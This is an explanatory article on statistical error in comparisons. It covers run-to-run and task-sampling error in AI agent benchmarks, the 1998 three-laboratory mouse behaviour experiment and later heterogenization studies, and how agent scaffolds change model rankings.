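One of the two randomness settings was a *temperature* of zero, at which a model should always choose the most likely next word and so repeat itself exactly. The scores still varied, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which word is ranked most likely. In one task, two runs at this setting were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

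The DeepSWE-preview model, with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. So for many of the tasks, whether a single run passed or failed would depend largely on chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

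### The standard error of a score

Repeated runs show how an agent varies on one fixed set of tasks. They cannot show how its score would have changed if the benchmark had contained other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set. If an agent attempts each task once and either passes or fails, then

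standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, this gives

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.05 points

and a 95% interval from about 66% to 74%. If the agent always got the same result on the same task, all of this error would come from the choice of tasks. For an agent that varies, the formula covers both sources of error, which combine as squares:

total error² = task error² + run error² ÷ number of runs

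Devstral 2, the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points. If an agent that scores 70% varies as much between runs, its task error is √(2.05² − 1.1²), or about 1.73 points.

| Runs of each task | Standard error on these 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.05 |
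| 5 | 0.49 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.73 |

The middle column applies when a developer only wants to know whether a change improved an agent's results on this benchmark. The right-hand column applies to claims about how well the agent fixes bugs in general, for which further repetition adds little after a few runs.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), another benchmark, shows a similar imbalance across 100 programming tasks with five runs each. The margins of error were 0.4 to 1.9 points for run-to-run variation and 3.3 to 5.5 points for the choice of tasks.

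Leaderboards do not always make clear which error they report. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench for publishing intervals that cover only run-to-run variation. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Opus 4.7 with the Claude Code scaffold at 68.9% ± 2.8 points. With the same balance of errors as in the example above, the choice of tasks alone would give an 89-task test a 95% margin of about 8 points, even after unlimited runs.

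Treating every run as a separate task is another mistake. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examines an analysis that counted five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as needed for the same 99.

Even the correct formula can understate the error if tasks come in related groups. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the true standard error was three times the simple estimate. SWE-bench's original tasks came from only 12 software projects, so an error estimate of 2.05 points may be too low for a claim about software in general.

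Adding more tasks will not remove an error that comes from the grader. When a language model does the grading, its verdicts depend partly on which model the tester chose and how they worded its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small.

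### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose model A passes 350 of 500 tasks and model B passes 370, for scores of 70% and 74%. If all the tester has is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.84 points

and a lead of 4 points could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.16). But both models attempted the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task:

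| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 310 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 60 | 90 |

The 400 tasks on which the models agree do not favour either of them. The lead comes entirely from the other 100, which B wins by 60 to 40. Using these counts,

√((100 ÷ 500 − 0.04²) ÷ 500) ≈ 1.99 points

The same 4-point lead is now barely significant (p ≈ 0.045). To get this precision without pairing, the tester would need about twice as many tasks. Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail the same tasks. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 202 tasks, and pairing would not improve precision.

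Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the error from the choice of tasks, but not the run-to-run variation, which is independent for each model. If each model's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, averaging ten runs of each reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.99 to 1.34 points. The smallest significant lead then falls from 3.9 points to 2.6. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

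With too few runs, a comparison can easily pick the wrong winner. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of agent and model by their averages over three runs, and the weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws of runs. Those combinations were close in ability, and rankings are more stable when the gap is larger. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times on a test of making programs faster, and the same agents came first, second and last each time.

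A leaderboard also involves many comparisons. Thirty agents make 435 pairs, so a tester who checks each pair at the 5% level should expect some false differences. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) instead sorts agents into tiers, using a test that keeps the chance of even one false division at 5%.

None of these calculations corrects for unequal equipment, such as one model having twice as much memory as the other. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until testers have documented and matched the setups.

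## Strain differences that depend on the laboratory

Matching two setups removes only the differences that the testers know about. *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999) describes an experiment that Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek ran simultaneously in Portland, Edmonton and Albany in 1998. They matched almost everything they could think of across the three mouse laboratories, but the results still differed.

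A *strain* is a line of animals, usually inbred, whose members are almost genetically identical. When two strains live under the same conditions but behave differently, researchers usually attribute the difference to genes. Comparing strains had become more important because geneticists were making *knockout* mice, which have a single gene disabled. These mice were often scarce, and usually only one laboratory tested their behavior. If strain differences change from one laboratory to the next, a single laboratory can attribute an effect to a gene that other laboratories would not find.

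### One experiment in three cities

Crabbe and colleagues used eight genotypes: six inbred strains, a cross between two of them, and a knockout that lacked one type of serotonin receptor. Each laboratory tested 128 mice, 16 of each genotype, with equal numbers of males and females. Every mouse took six tests in the same order.

| Day | Test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open field, an empty box 40 cm square | Distance travelled in 15 minutes |
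| 2 | Elevated plus maze | Arm entries, and time in the open arms |
| 3 | Rotating rod that speeds up | Balance |
| 4 | Water maze with a visible platform | Time to escape |
| 5 | Open field again, after cocaine | Change in distance since day 1 |
| 6–11 | Choice between water and 6% alcohol, in the home cage | Alcohol drunk |

All three sites used identical equipment and protocols. They gave the mice the same food and bedding, kept four or five to a cage, and cleaned the cages on the same days. Everyone wore gloves to handle the mice and did not use forceps. Testing began in each city between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m. local time on 20 April.

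The sites could not match some things, such as the tap water, the humidity and the layout of the rooms. The Portland laboratory had to put filters over its cages, and the sites got their cocaine and alcohol from different batches. The experimenters also differed, and the one in Edmonton was highly allergic to mice and wore a respirator during every test.

Crabbe and colleagues deliberately varied one condition, the origin of the mice. Many researchers believed that mice from a supplier behave differently from mice born in the laboratory, so half of the animals came from local litters and half arrived by truck or plane. Origin made almost no difference, although some of the mice spent two days travelling to Edmonton in winter. The shipped mice had five weeks to get used to their new quarters before the tests.

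### What changed with the site

Crabbe and colleagues give the size of each effect as a *partial omega squared*, the share of the variation in a score that a factor would account for if it were the only factor in the experiment:

partial ω² = factor's variance ÷ (factor's variance + unexplained variance)

A value of 0 means the factor made no difference, and a value near 1 means it accounted for almost everything. The formula compares each factor only with the unexplained variance, so the values for one measure do not add up to a meaningful total. In the table, a dash means the effect was not significant at the 1% level.

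| Measure | Genotype | Site | Genotype × site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, distance | .600 | .157 | .059 |
| Open field, vertical movements | .788 | .281 | – |
| Change in distance after cocaine | .338 | .053 | .086 |
| Plus maze, arm entries | .385 | .327 | .210 |
| Plus maze, time in open arms | .082 | .212 | .066 |
| Water maze, escape time | .221 | – | – |
| Alcohol drunk | .483 | – | – |

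Results depended most on the laboratory for arm entries and least for alcohol drinking. Site affected arm entries almost as much as genotype did. The interaction between site and genotype was also large, accounting for about 42% as much variance as genotype, so the differences between strains changed from city to city. The alcohol results were nearly the same in all three laboratories. C57BL/6J mice strongly preferred alcohol and DBA/2J mice avoided it, as researchers had known for decades.

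The site can also change scores without changing how strains compare. Site had a large effect on vertical movements but no significant interaction with strain, which suggests that each site raised or lowered every strain's score by a similar amount.

Interactions between strain and laboratory often came from one strain at one site. Mice of the 129/SvEvTac strain were much less active in Albany than elsewhere, and the hybrid mice reacted strongly to cocaine only in Portland. Crabbe and colleagues ruled out some explanations but did not find the cause. For example, Edmonton's cocaine came from a different source, but a stronger batch should have affected every strain there, and only the three related to strain 129 reacted more.

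Some of the disagreement was probably noise. Each site tested its mice in two groups a week apart, which let Crabbe and colleagues check whether a laboratory could reproduce its own strain averages. The correlations between the two weeks were .97, .74 and .87 for distance in the open field, but .32, .52 and .26 for time in the open arms. These are low estimates, since each average came from eight mice, but if a laboratory's strain ranking changes this much from one week to the next, it will not reliably match the ranking from another laboratory.

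### The knockout mice

The serotonin knockouts were the kind of animal that a single laboratory would normally have tested alone. Compared with control mice that had the working gene, they behaved as follows:

| Site | Arm entries in the plus maze | Distance in the open field |
|---|---|---|
| Portland | More (p = 0.02) | More (p = 0.002) |
| Albany | Somewhat fewer | More |
| Edmonton | No difference | No difference |

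Researchers in Portland would have concluded that losing the receptor makes a mouse more active. Researchers in Edmonton would have concluded that it has no effect on activity, and those in Albany would have reached different conclusions depending on the test.

Crabbe's laboratory in Portland reported in 1996 that these knockouts drank much more alcohol than the controls, and it had repeated the finding four times, according to unpublished data. In the 1998 experiment, none of the three sites, including Portland, found this difference. Crabbe and colleagues suggest that the knockout and control lines may have come to differ in other genes, or that something unnoticed may have changed in Portland, such as the staff who cared for the animals. Alcohol drinking was one of the measures on which the three sites agreed best, so a result that laboratories agree on in one month may still not hold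 later.

### Mice that would not leave the wall

Most A/J mice never escaped from the water maze. They swam along the wall, although the platform was visible. Crabbe and colleagues left the strain out of that analysis, so the water-maze figures cover only seven genotypes. The omission was sensible, but it also removed from the results a clear case of one strain reacting differently to the equipment.

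*IntelliCage* (Lipp, Krackow and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem that a second apparatus helped to resolve. Mice without the trkB receptor in the forebrain hugged the wall of a water maze and failed to learn it, even when the experimenters marked the platform. The researchers then took some of these mutants to an outdoor pen in Russia, where the mice learned to collect food from eight boxes around a shelter. Every third day the researchers put food inside the shelter, and normal mice quickly stopped going out to the boxes, but the mutants kept visiting them. The mutants had trouble changing a habit, but a tester with only the water maze could easily have concluded that they couldn't learn places.

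### An optimistic and a cautious reading

Crabbe and colleagues thought their results supported two readings. The optimistic one was that genotype mattered for every behaviour and that large strain differences are robust. Strains that were active in the open field were also active in the plus maze, with a correlation of .91 when the three sites were averaged.

Later comparisons over longer periods partly support this. In *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*, Crabbe (2004) compared strain averages from Edmonton in 2002 with those from other times and places. For open-field activity, the Edmonton averages accounted for 90% of the variance in each of four other studies, the oldest from 1953. Agreement was weaker for the plus maze, where a 1993 study shared only 37% of its variance with Edmonton's because three of the seven strains behaved very differently.

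Disabling one gene usually changes behaviour much less than replacing one inbred strain with another, so conditions specific to a laboratory can easily matter as much as the gene. Crabbe and colleagues therefore advise researchers to replicate a small effect in their own laboratory first, and then to use several laboratories and several tests of the same behavioural tendency before linking a gene to that tendency.

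The paper's figures are reason for somewhat more caution than its wording suggests. Crabbe and colleagues write that genotype accounted for 30 to 80% of the variability, but their table gives 22% for escape from the water maze and 8% for time in the open arms, a measure of anxiety on which the site mattered more than genotype.

### Why more mice in one laboratory do not help

A simple model shows what a tester can gain from more animals and what requires more laboratories. Write the score of animal *k*, from strain *i*, in laboratory *j*, as

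Y_ijk = μ + G_i + L_j + GL_ij + e_ijk

This is the earlier sum of four parts, with new letters and an added overall average, μ. G is the effect of the strain, L the effect of the laboratory, GL the interaction between them, and e the variation between individual animals. If the laboratories are a random sample of all those that might run the test, the interaction varies between laboratories with variance σ²_GL. Animals of the same strain in the same laboratory vary with variance σ²_e.

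Now test *n* animals of each strain in each of *J* laboratories. The average for strain 1 is

μ + G₁ + (average of *J* laboratory effects) + (average of *J* interactions) + (average of *Jn* animal errors)

The average for strain 2 has the same form. Subtracting one from the other cancels μ and the laboratory effects, because both strains were in the same laboratories. The true difference, G₁ − G₂, remains, along with the interactions and the animal errors. An average of *J* independent interactions has variance σ²_GL/J, and an average of *Jn* independent errors has variance σ²_e/(Jn). Each strain contributes both, and the variances add even though the averages are subtracted:

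variance of the difference = 2(σ²_GL/J + σ²_e/(Jn))

More animals per laboratory make *n* larger, which shrinks only the second term. Nothing shrinks the first term except more laboratories or a smaller interaction. In one laboratory with unlimited mice, the variance would still be 2σ²_GL. (The formula also works for AI models, with scaffolds in place of laboratories.)

The arm-entry results give an idea of the size of the problem. Their partial omega squared of .210 describes these three laboratories only. Rescaled to treat them as a sample of many, it corresponds to a σ²_GL of about 0.46 when σ²_e is 1. Three laboratories cannot fix this number precisely, and anything from about 0.2 to 1.2 would be compatible with the data. With 0.46, the standard error of a difference between two strains, measured in standard deviations between animals of one strain, is:

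| Laboratories | Mice per strain in each | Mice per strain in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.96 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.60 |

Testing ten times as many mice in one laboratory hardly improves the estimate, but spreading the original 16 over four laboratories reduces the error by about 40%.

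A laboratory working alone would not notice the problem, because it has only one value of the interaction for each strain and cannot separate it from the effect of the strain. It would calculate a standard error of √(2 ÷ 16), or 0.35, which is about a third of the true value. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations would therefore look significant, although the next laboratory might well find no difference or one in the opposite direction.

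In 2005, Kafkafi, Benjamini and colleagues, in *Genotype-environment interactions in mouse behavior*, proposed treating the laboratory as random in this way, so that a strain difference has to be large relative to both the interaction and the variation between animals. A single laboratory cannot measure σ²_GL, but it can borrow an estimate from earlier work in several laboratories. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* tested this idea. Three laboratories, one in the United States and two in Tel Aviv, repeated 152 comparisons from other groups' separate studies, covering six genotypes and the effects of an antidepressant. Using borrowed estimates of the interaction improved predictions of which findings would replicate.

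The correction lowers sensitivity, so some real differences will not reach significance. With 16 mice per strain, a laboratory that ignores the interaction needs a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations for significance. With the correction, it needs about 2.0 for arm entries and 1.1 for distance in the open field, where the interaction was smaller. The correction also assumes that the laboratory resembles those used to estimate the interaction.

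### Automation

Another way to reduce the error is to shrink the interaction itself. If much of it comes from people and handling, an automated cage should help. The best-studied example is the IntelliCage, which houses up to 16 mice together. Each corner has a small chamber with water bottles behind doors. As in AutonoMouse, the mice carry identity chips, and the cage records every visit, nose poke and lick.

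Krackow, Vannoni and colleagues (2010) tested 288 mice from three strains in four laboratories and found no significant interaction between strain and laboratory (*Consistent behavioral phenotype differences between inbred mouse strains in the IntelliCage*). Lipp and colleagues add that the amount of activity differed between laboratories but the strains kept the same order. Richter mentions an earlier comparison in which IntelliCages gave more reliable results than the open field and the water maze, even though the researchers had strictly standardized those tests.

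The null result of the four-laboratory experiment lets Krackow and colleagues rule out a large interaction with some confidence, but not a modest one. If the mice were evenly divided, each laboratory had 24 of each strain. An interaction as large as the one for arm entries in 1998 would then have been significant about 98% of the time, and one as large as that for distance in the open field about 73% of the time. These percentages are probably too high, because they treat mice that share a cage as independent.

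Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the IntelliCage. Lipp's laboratory developed it, and one of his co-authors on the 2024 review works for TSE Systems, which sells it.

Identical cages may also give consistent results because they share an artifact. As with the clicking valves, an artifact present in all four laboratories would look like a stable strain difference. The loud and quiet pumps in the study by Nachev and colleagues show that automated cages can have such artifacts.

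The 1998 results only partly support the case for home-cage testing. Alcohol drinking, the only test done in the home cage and the one with the least handling, showed no site effect. But escape from the water maze, which involved a lot of handling, also showed none.

### The housing study of 2026

Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Laboratory conditions matter* how much laboratories can still differ. They studied whether mice are better off alone or in groups of four. Four laboratories in a German research group received littermates of a single strain and followed shared protocols for housing, handling and testing. Each laboratory housed about 24 mice alone and 40 in groups.

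Averaged over the sites, housing made little difference to most measures, but for several of them the effect was in opposite directions at different sites. The researchers had expected a clear answer that would hold at every site. The table gives the difference between single and group housing in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the mice living alone scored higher, and asterisks mark significant results.

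| Measure | One site | Another site | All sites, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating in a forced swim test, males | −0.95* (site 1) | +0.83* (site 3) | +0.07 |
| Time in the open parts of a raised ring, females | −1.36* (site 2) | +0.64 (site 4) | −0.14 |
| Distance in the open field, males | −0.92* (site 1) | +0.70 (site 4) | +0.01 |

A laboratory that studied only males would have concluded that living alone changes how mice cope with stress if it were at site 1, and the opposite if it were at site 3. These contrasts are the most striking ones, though, and may not be typical. In each case, results for the other sex did not differ significantly between sites.

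Fighting varied at least as much. At site 4, 55% of the group-housed males had wounds, and the researchers had to remove one cage after severe fighting. No other site found any wounds, although site 2 recorded the most attacks after cage changes.

The study does not directly test automation or refute the IntelliCage result. Mallien and colleagues used one strain, so they could measure how housing interacts with the laboratory but not how strain does. They also used mostly conventional tests and picked the mice up by the tail, to reflect common practice. Part of their evidence favours automation, or at least central scoring. When staff at site 1 scored the nests, group-housed and singly housed females hardly differed (0.29 standard deviations). When one expert scored photographs without knowing the housing, the group-housed females had clearly better nests (1.28 standard deviations).

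But an automated cage would not have prevented the fighting. The sites also differed in feed and background noise, and site 1 used another type of cage. An animal in an IntelliCage still eats the local feed, hears the local noise and lives with its cage mates all day. Automation can remove only the part of the interaction between strain and laboratory that comes from handling and scoring.

### The standardization fallacy

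Researchers usually respond to variable results by controlling conditions more tightly. Hanno Würbel, who studies animal welfare and behaviour, called the hope that this will make results reproducible the "standardization fallacy". Voelkl, Würbel and colleagues (2021) explain in *standardization fallacy* that fixing the conditions makes an experiment more sensitive, but can also make the animals so unrealistically alike that the results don't hold for any other laboratory's animals.

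When one laboratory uses mice of the same age in identical cages, it reduces the σ²_e term in the variance formula, which is the variation between its animals. It does not reduce σ²_GL, because other laboratories will have settled on other conditions. Its results therefore look more precise, but the error it cannot detect on its own is unchanged, so a local peculiarity becomes easier to mistake for a fact about the strain.

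If every laboratory adopted the same conditions, σ²_GL would shrink, but Crabbe warns that they would all miss any genetic effect that does not appear under those conditions, and could waste a lot of time on effects that appear only under them. Laboratories would also find it hard to agree on a standard. For example, two of the three researchers in the 1998 experiment normally test mice during the light half of the day, and the third tests them during the dark half.

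The alternative is *heterogenization*, which means deliberately varying the conditions in a balanced way. Voelkl et al. (2020) recommend it. A laboratory might test half of each strain at 8 weeks of age and half at 16, instead of testing every mouse at 12 weeks. The balance is essential because if most of the older mice belonged to one strain, the laboratory could not separate the effect of age from the effect of strain.

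How much this can help depends on where the interaction comes from. Let σ²_V be the part due to the conditions that the laboratory varies, and σ²_R the part due to everything else. If the laboratory divides its animals evenly among *K* independently chosen conditions, the interaction's contribution to the variance falls from

σ²_V + σ²_R to σ²_V/K + σ²_R

If age and cage furniture accounted for a fifth of the interaction, spreading the mice over four combinations of the two would reduce the interaction by only 15%, and no number of combinations could reduce it by more than 20%.

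### Six laboratories, two designs

In an earlier experiment in a single laboratory, varying just two conditions had made results almost perfectly reproducible across four repetitions. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, then tried this method in six laboratories. Each laboratory compared 32 mice of the C57BL/6NCrl strain with 32 of the DBA/2NCrl strain on 29 measures from five tests.

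Every laboratory ran the experiment twice. In the standardized version, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the heterogenized version, they were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or something to climb on, with all four combinations of age and cage item included. Otherwise the laboratories followed their usual practices, so they differed far more than the laboratories in 1998 had, including in lighting, handling, bedding and much of the equipment.

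Some strain differences reversed between cities. In Giessen, DBA/2 mice investigated a new object much longer than C57BL/6 mice did, but in Zürich they investigated it for less time. The reversal in Zürich occurred in the heterogenized version, so varying age and furniture did not prevent it. More often, the laboratory changed the size of a difference but not its direction.

To compare the two designs, Richter and colleagues calculated an F-ratio for the interaction between strain and laboratory. It would average about 1 if strain differences did not vary between laboratories. Across the 29 measures, it averaged 6.3 with the standardized design and 4.8 with the heterogenized one. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the p-value rose to 0.076 when the analysis accounted for the position of the cages in the rack. Richter and colleagues judged the benefit too weak to deal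 with the large variation between laboratories.

Even this improvement may exaggerate the method's benefit. An F-ratio divides the disagreement between laboratories by the variation between animals, so it also falls when the animals vary more. The heterogenized mice tended to vary more, on 23 of the 29 measures in one strain and 18 in the other. The extra variation has some value, because a larger visible error makes a laboratory less likely to overstate a local result, but it does not bring the laboratories' results closer together. The 29 measures also came from the same animals, and many of them overlap, such as the time spent and the distance moved in the same zone, so they are not 29 independent pieces of evidence.

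### Several experimenters

Age and cage furniture may have been poor choices of factors to vary. Crabbe and colleagues had suggested that the person doing the testing might matter more, though they had no evidence that the respirator worn by the experimenter in Edmonton affected the mice. In 2020 Richter proposed that laboratories divide the testing among several people.

von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, tested the proposal in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück. Four people in each laboratory ran the same comparison of two strains, one after another, with about 12 mice per strain each. For the standardized design, the researchers used all the mice of one randomly chosen person. For the heterogenized design, they took four mice per strain from each of the other three. Nobody knew during testing which design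 their mice would end up in.

The three laboratories disagreed substantially on half of the ten measures. In one laboratory C57BL/6J mice reared up on their hind legs less often than DBA/2N mice, in another they did so more often, and in the third there was no difference. Using several experimenters did not significantly improve the agreement (p = 0.31). The researchers repeated the analysis with ten other ways of assigning people to the two designs, and only one showed a significant improvement.

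Their breakdown of the variance suggests why. The laboratory accounted for a median of 25% of the variation in a measure and the experimenter for only 5%, even though the experimenters worked at different times, which should have exaggerated the differences between them. If the interaction divides in the same proportion, averaging over three experimenters would reduce its variance from 30 parts to about 27. An experiment with ten measures could easily miss such a small gain, so the null result does not prove that extra experimenters are useless. The estimates are also imprecise, and experimenters may matter more in tests that require a lot of handling.

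According to von Kortzfleisch and colleagues, heterogenization within one laboratory generally makes results easier to repeat in that laboratory. Varying the laboratory itself seems to be the most effective way to get results that hold elsewhere, because it changes the water, the noise, the staff and all the unknown factors together. They cite a simulation based on existing data in which spreading a study over two to four laboratories made its results more reproducible. Such studies are hard to organise but need not use more animals. Based on the arm-entry figures from 1998, a researcher with 16 mice per strain would gain far more by sending 12 of them to three other laboratories than by buying another 144.

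## Model differences that depend on the scaffold

Testers who compare AI models face much the same choice as the researcher with 16 mice. They can repeat a test many times with one scaffold or spread the runs over several. A scaffold that helps two models equally doesn't change the gap between them, so model A will still be better than model B with a different scaffold as long as A's average lead is larger than the interaction between model and scaffold.

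### Equal gains, unequal gains and reversals

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which two models' scores on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks fell by the same amount when the models switched from a scaffold built for programming to a general-purpose one.

| | SWE-Agent | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
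| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% |
| Claude's lead | 22 points | 22 points |

The match may be a coincidence, since 50 tasks are too few to measure either drop precisely, and a third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points from the same change. The two drops also match only in percentage points, since Claude kept half of its passes and GPT-5 only about a quarter.

In the second case, changing the scaffold raises or lowers the models' scores by different amounts but leaves their order the same. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once each, and scored the finished work out of 100 with partial credit.

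| | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 |
| Sol's lead | 5.9 | 45.6 |

Sol is the better of the two models with either scaffold, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the scaffold. That size matters to a buyer who would accept a slightly weaker model for a lower price.

The third case is a reversal. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks two of the models passed in each of two runs.

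| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Average lead | HY4 by 4.5 | DeepSeek by 4.5 |

Identical reruns of a model gave a different result on about 13% of these tasks. That implies a standard error of about 2.4 tasks for the 9-task swing, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Chance probably explains some of it, because DeepSeek's gain from OpenCode was the largest difference between scaffolds that Liu and Han found on these tasks. On 445 other tasks, most of them easier, DeepSeek's scores with the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points.

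Unlike unequal gains, a reversal does not depend on the scale, because any scale that ranks higher scores above lower ones will show it.

Large leads between models usually survive a change of scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemma-4-31B with all seven scaffolds, by 11 to 19 points. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost identical averages, and Terra led with four scaffolds and Luna with three. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that a new scaffold changes scores but mostly preserves the order of the agents. It argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard test. Reversals are mainly a problem for models with close scores, but those are often the models that buyers and leaderboard maintainers are trying to tell apart.

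### Measured effects

According to Epoch AI, the choice of scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified more than anything else in the setup. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both figures are maximums, so one poor scaffold could account for much of either change.

The largest collection of such comparisons is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at individual tasks. With the same model, scaffolds built for one benchmark beat a generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the 50 SWE-bench tasks. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used only one of these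 two scaffolds would have favoured one company's models without knowing it.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used an expanded version of the HAL data to estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, anything from almost 0 to 0.58 is plausible.

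METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found much smaller effects. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Critics suspected that METR was underrating models by using its own scaffolds instead of commercial products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a check of this on two models. METR had tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, and retested it with Anthropic's Claude Code. It had tested GPT-5 with Triframe, which drafts several possible actions and rates them before carrying one out, and retested it with OpenAI's Codex.

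METR then resampled its data many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant. In separate preliminary results from METR, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If those results hold up, METR had already matched each model with a suitable scaffold, which would leave less room for the commercial products to do better.

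Most studies of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice, so they cannot separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han measured the variation due to chance by rerunning every model with nothing changed. They used Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with no network access except to the model. Changing the scaffold altered the result on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model altered it on 26%. The scaffolds' average scores across seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

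One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. On the 445 other tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores with the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a significant difference (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger differences with frontier models. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general research tasks, and published the hypotheses in advance. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Opus depended on the scaffold more than the weaker Claude models did on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models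 would depend on it less.

In the same study, the ranking of two leading models may have reversed with the scaffold. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 76.4% to 69.4% on the harder questions. With a scaffold that writes a plan first, then carries it out, Gemini won by 86.0% to 82.2%. The gap moved by about 11 points, and Starace's intervals imply a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the shift is barely significant. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a full web browser in place of a search tool, so the planning step may not be the cause. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made a planning scaffold unusually helpful.

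Rankings can also depend on the scaffold in tests of rule-following. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models with five scaffolds on 156 banking cases. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, had the highest compliance rate of the four when the scaffold included a reviewer (93.6%) and the lowest when the model had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's rank among three models changed with the scaffold on a customer service test. That test had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so the result of a single task changed a model's score by 6.7 percentage points.

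These results conflict less than they seem. Liu and Han compared three mature products, and METR compared mature products with scaffolds it already trusted. Most of the biggest effects come from comparisons that include a bare or general-purpose scaffold, or a model that cannot work with one scaffold's tools.

### Is the scaffold more important than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models have similar ability. They tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice.

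| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

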